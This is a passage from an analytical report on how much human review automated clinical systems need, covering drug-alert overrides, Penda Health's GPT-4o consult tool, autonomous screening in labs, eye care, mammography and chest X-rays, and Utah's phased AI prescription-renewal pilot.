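The clearest figures on harm come from an intensive-care study by Wong and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues summarize. After prescribers overrode alerts, the study counted 16.5 potential and definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap was widest for kidney alerts (30.8 against 0) and narrowest for dose alerts (17.6 against 11.1). Patients with inappropriate overrides also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer. The overrides may not have caused all of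 that difference, because the sickest patients may both stay longest and receive the most hurried prescriptions.

Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 alerts and Wong's rates apply to both. Prescribers on Ward A override 900 alerts, and 10% of these overrides are inappropriate. Prescribers on Ward B override only 600, but 60% of these overrides are inappropriate.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
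| Override rate | 90% | 60% |
| Inappropriate overrides | 90 | 360 |
| Events after inappropriate overrides | 15 | 59 |
| Appropriate overrides | 810 | 240 |
| Events after appropriate overrides | 22 | 7 |
| Total events | 37 | 66 |

Ward B has the better override rate and nearly twice as many events. More generally, if o is the override rate and q the share of overrides that are inappropriate, the expected number of events per 100 alerts is:

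o × (16.5q + 2.74(1 − q))

If the share of overrides that are inappropriate stays fixed, moving from the lowest override rate in the 2020 review to the highest roughly doubles the number of events. If the override rate stays fixed, raising the inappropriate share from zero to 100% multiplies the number of events by six.

A target for the override rate can therefore backfire. Suppose Ward A's managers demand a rate of 60%, and prescribers comply by accepting every third alert they would have overridden, without getting better at telling good alerts from bad. They make 30 fewer inappropriate overrides and 270 fewer appropriate ones. This avoids at most about 12 events but changes 270 orders that reviewers would have approved. Some of those patients will go without a drug they need, as four did in the hard-stop trial, and an override log does not record that kind of harm.

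### When software should act on an alert

If software acted on its own alerts, it would cancel or change the order itself. Little would change for patients whose prescribers already accept the alert. The other cases are the ones the prescriber would have overridden. There, automatic execution prevents a loss L whenever the override would have been wrong, and causes a loss M whenever it would have been right. If a is the share of overrides that are appropriate, acting is better than advising when:

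(1 − a)·L > a·M, or L/M > a/(1 − a)

This condition does not include the override rate, which determines how many patients the decision affects but not which arrangement is better. The condition leaves out the time prescribers would save and assumes the software would make the right change whenever its warning was valid.

In Nanji's figures, 92% of allergy alert overrides were appropriate. Automatic execution would reverse 71 right decisions per 100 alerts to correct six wrong ones, so it would make sense only if ignoring a valid allergy alert did at least 11.5 times as much harm as blocking a good order. For kidney alerts the required ratio is only about 0.14, so automatic execution would do less harm overall even if a wrongly changed order did several times as much harm as an ignored valid warning.

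These averages can hide important exceptions. Poly and colleagues report that prescribers overrode about two-thirds of the allergy alerts that listed anaphylaxis, which can be fatal. For such a patient, ignoring a valid alert could easily be more than 11.5 times as harmful as switching to another drug. A hospital could therefore block an order when the patient's record lists anaphylaxis, and only advise the prescriber when it lists an old rash.

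Results from one hospital may not hold in another, or even in the same kind of ward a few years later. Wong and colleagues studied kidney alerts in intensive care twice. Reviewers found 27% of the overrides appropriate in records from 2009 to 2011, and 87.5% in records from 2016 and 2017. The harm ratio needed to justify automatic execution would be about 0.4 by the earlier figures and 7 by the later ones. A hospital therefore needs a recent audit of an alert before it lets software act on that alert.

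Making an alert more forceful is a poor remedy when the alert is usually wrong. Poly and colleagues recommend switching off alerts of little clinical value and showing minor ones without interrupting the clinician. They would keep hard stops for drug interactions, kidney problems and risks to older patients, where reviewers most often found overrides inappropriate.

A high approval rate is just as ambiguous, whether for drug orders or a coding agent's commands, and someone has to check a random sample of the approvals to interpret it. Studies of overrides seldom make the equivalent check on alerts that prescribers followed, because they examine the ones prescribers rejected.

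### Weaknesses in the records

The recorded reasons are statements of intention, typed or clicked in a hurry. Poly and colleagues point out that the records did not confirm that physicians who chose "will monitor" did so. A patient taking the heart drug digoxin who starts verapamil can be seriously harmed if nobody checks the digoxin level. "Patient has tolerated this before" can also be wrong. In one case, a prescriber gave that reason when ordering the antibiotic vancomycin, and the patient developed a rash.

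The log also records each order separately. If a physician cancels an order and enters it again two hours later, the first alert may count as accepted even though the patient receives both drugs. The hard-stop trial's ten-minute window would have missed the second order. Refills instead inflate the override count, because one decision to keep a patient on a drug can appear as a dozen overrides in a year.

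Chart reviewers can work only with what somebody wrote down, so two pharmacists who apply the same criteria to the same incomplete chart will tend to make the same mistake. High agreement between reviewers therefore doesn't show that their judgments are correct. In the 2020 review, agreement measured by kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. Some of the studies also reviewed only a tiny sample of all the alerts.

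There is also no agreed way to measure alert fatigue, which people often blame for high override rates. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reviews covered override rates, but only three covered whether the overrides were appropriate.

A high override rate is poor evidence of alert fatigue. If prescribers override 90% of alerts on the first morning and 90% a year later, it is more likely that the alerts were never much use. Ray and colleagues propose identifying fatigue by a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences such as a busy season. Nobody has yet validated this measure.

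They also use Nanji's figures to question whether fatigue, the usual explanation, is the main cause of overrides. If it were, prescribers would be expected to override every type of alert at a similar rate, but the rates in the table range from 28.6% to 85%. Prescribers may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions in particular. If so, explaining the danger more clearly might do more good than cutting the number of interaction alerts, which could remove some valid warnings.

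### What alerts achieve on average

Override records have no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without the alert. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so decision support would raise the figure to about 45%.

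The effect on patients' health was much smaller. Thirty trials reported outcomes such as reaching a blood-pressure target or avoiding a bleed, and the median improvement was 0.3 points. The evidence is especially limited for drug interactions. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* searched for controlled studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 and found eight.

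Results varied widely across trials. In a quarter of them, recommended care rose by between 10 and 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. Systems that required a reason for declining the advice raised recommended care by 4.8 points more than those that didn't. Systems that let the clinician carry out the recommended action on the spot raised it by 4.4 points more than those that didn't, and they make a warning more like a draft order that a person still has to send. These comparisons are between different trials, so the features may not have caused the gains.

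### A language model that checks the clinician

Most drug alerts follow fixed rules. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model called AI Consult for a broader check. The clinician acts and the AI reviews, which reverses the usual roles in human review of AI. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri would otherwise have sent an infant home. She credits AI Consult with leading her to a heart murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

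*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes so far whenever the clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. If it finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician may ignore. A serious concern produces a red pop-up, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing but is free to reject.

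Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but that was too late, because clinicians had often already explained the plan to the patient and it was awkward to take it back. The threshold for red alerts also needed adjusting, because in early tests the tool raised them for gaps in the patient's history that were real but too common for clinicians to fill every time.

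The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool. 108 independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which visits had involved the tool. The first column below compares the two groups after an initial month of familiarization. The other columns show how often the raters found an error, grouped by the last colour the tool assigned.

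| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Error rate, last alert green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 10% | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 13% | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. Except for tests, its colours helped indicate where the errors were, but not reliably. Raters found no significant error in about a third of the treatment plans that clinicians had left in red, and found a significant error in a third of those marked green.

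Penda's main measure of ignored warnings was the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. To learn how many visits would end that way without visible warnings, Penda also ran the tool for some clinicians without showing them its output. In the first weeks, the share was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so the visible warnings were changing very little. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and showed them how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

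Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid triggering red alerts. The share of their visits in which some part of the record was initially red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%.

Two patients died after warnings from the tool apparently went unseen. One was a young adult with chest pain in the comparison group, where the tool raised several red alerts but did not show them to clinicians. The other was an infant in the group with access. The tool flagged the infant's low oxygen level early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively harmed a patient.

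There are reasons to discount the results somewhat. Some of the gain may be better record-keeping, because the tool encouraged longer notes and the raters judged the visits from those notes. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The median visit was 3.4 minutes longer with the tool, or about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error prevented, although the tool also prevented other errors in that time. A week later, patients in both groups were about equally likely to feel better.

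In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomized trial to test whether patients benefited. It followed more than 9,000 patients of 103 clinicians at Penda in the spring and summer of 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest benefit. Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher with the tool, and this time the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

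Agweyu and colleagues also asked a panel of Kenyan family physicians to review 1,000 red alerts. The panel considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of alerts, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel found the clinicians' decisions justified 28.4% of the time. With allergy alerts, by contrast, the advice was usually wrong and the people who rejected it were usually right.

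By the earlier formula, this makes red alerts a better candidate for automatic execution, but software can't carry out many of the recommended actions. Taking a missing temperature or completing an examination requires someone in the room with the patient. Automatic execution would also put all of the unsafe advice into effect, about 42 cases per 1,000 alerts, some of which a clinician might have stopped.

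Records from an earlier version of the tool allow an estimate of how many harmful recommendations clinicians would stop. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from the summer of 2024. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, or 7.8%. Penda's own staff had found none in an audit of 100 cases. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none would be below one in a thousand, so the two groups probably applied different standards or saw different kinds of cases. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes. The clinicians therefore kept out 42%, which is within the range of catch rates from the experiments with planted errors. The panel also found 118 encounters in which a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone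 from the final version.

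## Clinical services that removed a human reading

At Penda's clinics, a person always had the final say. Other medical services have removed a human reading from part of their work and measured the results. Four have published enough to compare: blood testing, eye screening for people with diabetes, mammography and chest X-rays. In each, cases that the software classifies as normal get less human review or none, while people still review doubtful ones. A false alarm therefore mainly takes up staff time, but a miss can delay a patient's diagnosis.

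### Blood tests

Traditionally, a technician and then a clinical biochemist review each test result before it reaches the doctor, as *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* explains. They look for problems such as a clotted sample, a patient mix-up or a failed calibration. With autoverification, a computer releases results that pass fixed rules and holds the rest for staff. The laboratory's own medical staff write and test the rules, according to *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*.

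*Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* describes a typical set of checks for clotting tests. The computer first checks that the instrument has passed its quality control and reported no error. It then holds any result that is dangerously abnormal, falls outside a set range, or differs too much from the patient's previous result (a "delta check"). In the second half of 2017, over 90% of results for each test passed, as did 79% of whole samples. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports that a thyroid-testing system released 75% of 57,488 specimens over three months in 2022.

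The share of tests released can overstate the labour saved. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, the computer released 71% of tests but only 21% of tubes. One tube often supplies several tests, and if the computer holds any of them, a person still has to deal with that patient's results.

Before the thyroid system went into full use, two senior technologists rechecked 151 of the 4,540 specimens it had released in a trial run and found no errors. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, which would be some 860 of the 43,224 specimens released later. The rules did pick out cases that needed attention, since about nine in ten of a sample of 381 held specimens needed a retest or a further look at the patient's other results.

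### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. The software in this case is often used for patients who would otherwise not have been examined.

Staff in an ordinary doctor's office take four photographs of the retina, and a system called IDx-DR checks their quality and gives a result on the spot. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist. If not, nobody reads the photographs, and the usual advice is to repeat the examination in a year. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of an expert reading centre, which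 had wider, three-dimensional photographs and a second type of retinal scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then authorized the system, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had approved in any field of medicine.

Among the 819 people with complete results, the system detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity, the share of people without more than mild disease whom it cleared, was 90.7%. Of the 581 people it cleared (71% of the total), 25, or 4.3%, had more than mild disease. That share would probably be lower in everyday use, because the researchers recruited extra people at higher risk.

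The missed cases were mostly the less severe ones. The system caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, or 47 of 51 when the reading centre also used the second scan. Earlier studies measured ophthalmologists against the same grading standard and found average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, so specialists miss cases too.

The system could not grade the photographs of 33 people, ten of whom had the disease, so a clinic should treat "no result" as a reason for referral. It also did not flag 19 people with possible signs of glaucoma or macular degeneration, which it was not built to detect. A specialist might have noticed these signs.

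*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on labour at a busy eye clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists. The trial randomly assigned the clinic to use the AI's results on 51 days and to work without them on 54. On the AI days, 331 of the 494 eligible patients (67%) got an all-clear and finished their visit without seeing a specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour, compared with 1.14 on the other days, a gain of 40%.

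The specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour on days with and without the AI, so the whole gain came from patients whom the AI handled alone. Other patients took the freed places because demand far exceeded the clinic's capacity. In a clinic with empty appointments, the same software might only have left the specialists idle. The number of treatments scheduled per day did not rise (0.61 with the AI and 0.70 without, a difference that could be due to chance).

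In Bangladesh, the AI had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0% when compared with human graders. Those rates imply that it missed disease in about five of the 331 patients it cleared. Researchers from the system's maker worked on both trials, and newer evidence has the same weakness. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a competing system, also with authors from that system's maker.

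Access may be the greater benefit. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the randomized ACCESS trial, in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye examination to 100%. If half of patients never visit a specialist, a system that screens every patient finds far more disease than even an excellent specialist would, despite missing 13% of cases.

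### One mammogram reader instead of two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two readers. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring mammograms, and the radiologists switched on these marks only after looking for themselves. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

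In the AI group, 7.2% of the examinations had a score of 10, so about 92% had a single reader. The software failed to process 342 examinations, which went to standard double reading. The table combines the screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

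| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

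The higher sensitivity comes mainly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of them might never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them did no good. But most were small invasive cancers, and the AI group had no more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts than the control group.

MASAI removed one reader and gave the remaining one the AI's risk score and marks. This combination did at least as well as two unaided radiologists, with 44% fewer readings. But the trial had no group in which two radiologists both used the AI, so it can't show how many more cancers a second reader would have found.

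The remaining reader mattered. The software flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%. Recalling the other 400 women automatically could have raised the number of false alarms in the AI group by about half.

Results elsewhere are similar. In Denmark, AI-assisted reading reduced the reading workload by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5% while finding one more cancer per thousand women, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. MASAI took place in one part of Sweden and used one make of mammography machine and one AI product, but many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening.

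### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

One radiologist usually reads a chest X-ray, so automatic reporting removes the only specialist reading. The software issues a report by itself only when it rates the image as very likely to be normal. This threshold needs to be strict because software can miss abnormalities. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, a general detection program called ChestEye labelled 1,089 X-rays as free of heart and lung findings, but 93 of them had findings.

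When software screens chest X-rays, a stricter threshold makes it clear fewer images but also miss fewer abnormal ones. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) measured this trade-off on past X-rays from four Danish hospitals. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, the software could clear 24.5% of unremarkable images while missing 0.1% of remarkable ones, 47.1% while missing 1%, or 52.7% while missing 2%. The hospitals' own radiology reports had missed 12.8% of the remarkable images.

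The software's mistakes were worse, however. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports that when the software was set to the same sensitivity as the radiologists, it made critical misses in 2.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the software does not. In the break-even formula, the average loss L from an uncaught error is higher for the software, so it has to miss fewer cases than a radiologist to do as little harm.

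The number of images that qualify depends heavily on the patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, and the table uses its counts for six of them.

| Patients | Images cleared | Abnormal images missed | Errors among cleared images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, preventive check-ups | 54.8% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,088 |
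| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 71.5% | 3.8% | 1 in 1,250 |
| India, general population | 99.8% | 33% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Netherlands, hospital patients | 53.0% | 8.0% | 1 in 49 |
| United Kingdom, hospital patients | 15.0% | 0.4% | 1 in 45 |
| Denmark, hospital patients | 8.5% | 0.9% | 1 in 13 |

The last two columns can give opposite impressions. The Danish row comes from an earlier study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues. The software caught over 99% of abnormal images, but 72% of all the images were abnormal, so even a few misses made up a large share of the small number it cleared. In the Indian study, the software missed a third of the abnormal images, yet only one in a thousand cleared images was wrong, because very few patients had an abnormality. A hospital therefore needs both figures, measured on its own patients. The review's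 average of 42% of images cleared is little help because it gives a set of 810 images the same weight as one of 1.3 million.

The Moscow study is the largest done on a live stream of patients. Vasilev reports clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of 575,549 examinations in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, and the review puts the cost saving at 43.7%. The software was cautious, treating even age-related changes as "not normal". But the city's own diagnostic centre ran the study, and the study's lead author also led the review that rates it highly. The review also lists no false alarms among the 260,000 or so images that the software held back, which probably reflects how the researchers counted more than how well the software performed.

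Estimates of what radiologists miss vary just as much. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, two institutions confirmed clinically relevant misses in only 0.1% of 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported. That figure excludes misses that an AI had not first flagged and those that didn't matter to the patient. It is also a share of all the X-rays, whereas the Danish figure of 12.8% is a share of the remarkable ones.

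### How much each service gave up

| Service | Reading removed | Cases affected | Next chance to catch a miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | All laboratory readings | 75–79% of samples in two laboratories | The doctor who ordered the test | Laboratories' own checks |
| Eye screening | The specialist's reading | 67–71% of patients | Next year's screening | Prospective accuracy trial and randomized productivity trial, both with the maker's researchers |
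| Mammograms | The second of two readings | About 92% | The other radiologist, then the next screening | Randomized trial with public and charitable funding |
| Chest X-rays | The only radiologist's reading | 8.5% to 99.8% | The treating doctor | Mostly retrospective |

The best evidence, from the MASAI trial, supports the smallest change. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial can't justify removing both readers. Companies are already going further. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist.

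A later step protects patients only if someone has a reason to doubt the result. A doctor who sees a potassium level that doesn't fit the patient can repeat the test the same day. A patient wrongly cleared in eye screening has another chance to be diagnosed a year later, but only if they come back. A "normal" chest X-ray report may lead the doctor to stop looking for the cause of a cough, so the patient may return only when the disease is more advanced.

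### Radiologists' objections

In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulties from a British perspective. They favour cautious adoption, partly because radiologists often cannot read X-rays promptly. An estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report.

One difficulty is that "normal" has no agreed meaning. An image that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may be alarming in a young adult. Even a normal image can mislead, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows. Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition, and would let the treating doctor ask for a radiologist's reading. Such a request would help the smoker, whose doctor has reason to worry, but not someone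 with a rare tumour and no symptoms.

For rare findings, Vasilev and colleagues propose having two independent AI products read each image and sending it to a radiologist if either flags a problem. They estimate this would still save 40.4% of the cost. They also expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors, but that is too optimistic because two products trained on similar images may both miss the same unusual disease.

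Software can also get worse when a hospital buys new equipment or begins to serve different patients. Hospitals would normally notice this when radiologists disagreed with the software, but that can't happen if no radiologist reads the images. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. Suppose a hospital clears 100 images a day and a radiologist rereads five of them. If one cleared image in 1,250 is wrong, as in the visa centres, the radiologist will see an error about once every 250 days. If a new X-ray machine raises the error rate to one in 20, an error will turn up about every four days. A small sample is therefore a good way to detect a system that has broken down, but a poor way to find rare misses. Laboratories have an advantage because their systems also check the instrument before releasing a result.

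Radiologists also worry that if they see mostly abnormal images, they may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees may never acquire it. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal images back into radiologists' lists and giving trainees a selection of them. The work left for specialists is also harder. In Bangladesh, the eligible patients who still needed a specialist on AI days averaged 2.80 for complexity, compared with 1.06 on other days.

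A list with a higher share of abnormal images also has a benefit, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the risk scores partly for this reason, hoping to make them more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones.

Liability is the least settled of these problems. The instructions for most commercial radiology software make the professional who uses it responsible for every decision, which makes little sense if no professional sees the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Such a contract gives the maker a financial reason to keep errors rare, but an injured patient can use it only if someone discovers the missed diagnosis.

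## Rules that grant autonomy in tiers

Most services that removed a human reading chose a threshold and then measured the results. A regulator can instead grant autonomy in stages, requiring more human review while a system is new or where a mistake would be serious. The most detailed public example is Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive certain rules so companies can test AI under supervision.

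### How Utah's agreement works

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. The service opened in January 2026.

Suppose the patient who takes lisinopril, one of about 190 drugs on the agreement's list, asks Doctronic for a renewal. The patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle. The software checks the Surescripts network's records for a more recent prescription and asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a physician licensed in Utah. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

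The software may not renew prescriptions for controlled drugs, start a new treatment or change an existing one. These limits and the escalation rules apply throughout, while physicians' review of the AI's decisions shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
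| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. One benchmark is the share of requests the AI approves, which the company could raise by making the software less careful.

Some press reports differ from the agreement on how many renewals doctors must review before the software acts alone. *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah*, which draws on a Politico story, says doctors review the first 250 renewals for each drug class. The agreement and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) both give a total of 250 patients. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a per-class count would require at least 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, doctors may see many of the drugs only once or not at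 all.

Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, physicians review the renewals of all 1,000 patients in phase two, and sampling starts in phase three. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will check a 10% sample in phase two. The state can amend the plan in writing, but a letter it sent in April 2026 still describes phase two as review soon after each prescription goes out.

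### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. However, diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-standing prescription is still safe.

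In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The table converts the data sheet's percentages, as reported by Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
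| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
| Neither physician agreed | 3% of recommendations | 22 |
| AI escalated the request | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician agreed with escalating | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Physician thought it overcautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate is generous because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first physician did not approve. In those cases, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The second review could therefore only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, they might have questioned some of those too.

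The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement is probably about how cautious to be. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

The AI made about four overcautious escalations for every renewal that neither physician would approve. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. In its data sheet, the state welcomes the caution and adds that "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

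About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its software and physicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as between none and "minor-to-moderate".

About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. That could mean fewer than 250 patients had used it or that the state wanted more evidence. The 12-month agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension it allows.

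Utah has gone further with other companies. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At about the same time, the state added two more pilots, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). The state therefore did not treat one pilot's ban on new prescriptions as a general rule.

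### The medical board's objections

In a letter dated April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It objected on medical grounds that every refill requires a fresh assessment to adjust the dose and check for side effects and new drug interactions. Without one, a patient may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years.

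The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, the AI carries out such an assessment each time, and a physician approves every renewal in phase one. Doctronic must show consistent safety before phase two begins, and the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

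The state's answer is strongest for phase one, when a physician must approve everything before it goes out. The state says less about the later phases, which are the reason for running the pilot. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous under such plans. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

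Even in phase one, a physician's signature is weaker protection than the letter implies. In the experiment with AI-drafted patient messages, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary clinics, where covering clinicians work through queues of refill requests with little individual review of recent tests. This supports the state's argument that the AI should not have to meet a standard that clinics don't meet, but it also makes a physician's approval less reassuring.

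### What a clean record can prove

Suppose phase one ends without an error. If the software's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That bound is about 1.2% for 250 cases and 0.3% for 1,000. If Doctronic then renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, 250 error-free cases would still be compatible with about 1,200 wrong renewals a year.

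The shortcut of dividing three by the number of cases works only when reviewers find no errors. If they find any, the bound has to be calculated from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of seeing any particular number of errors. The table shows exact one-sided 95% bounds.
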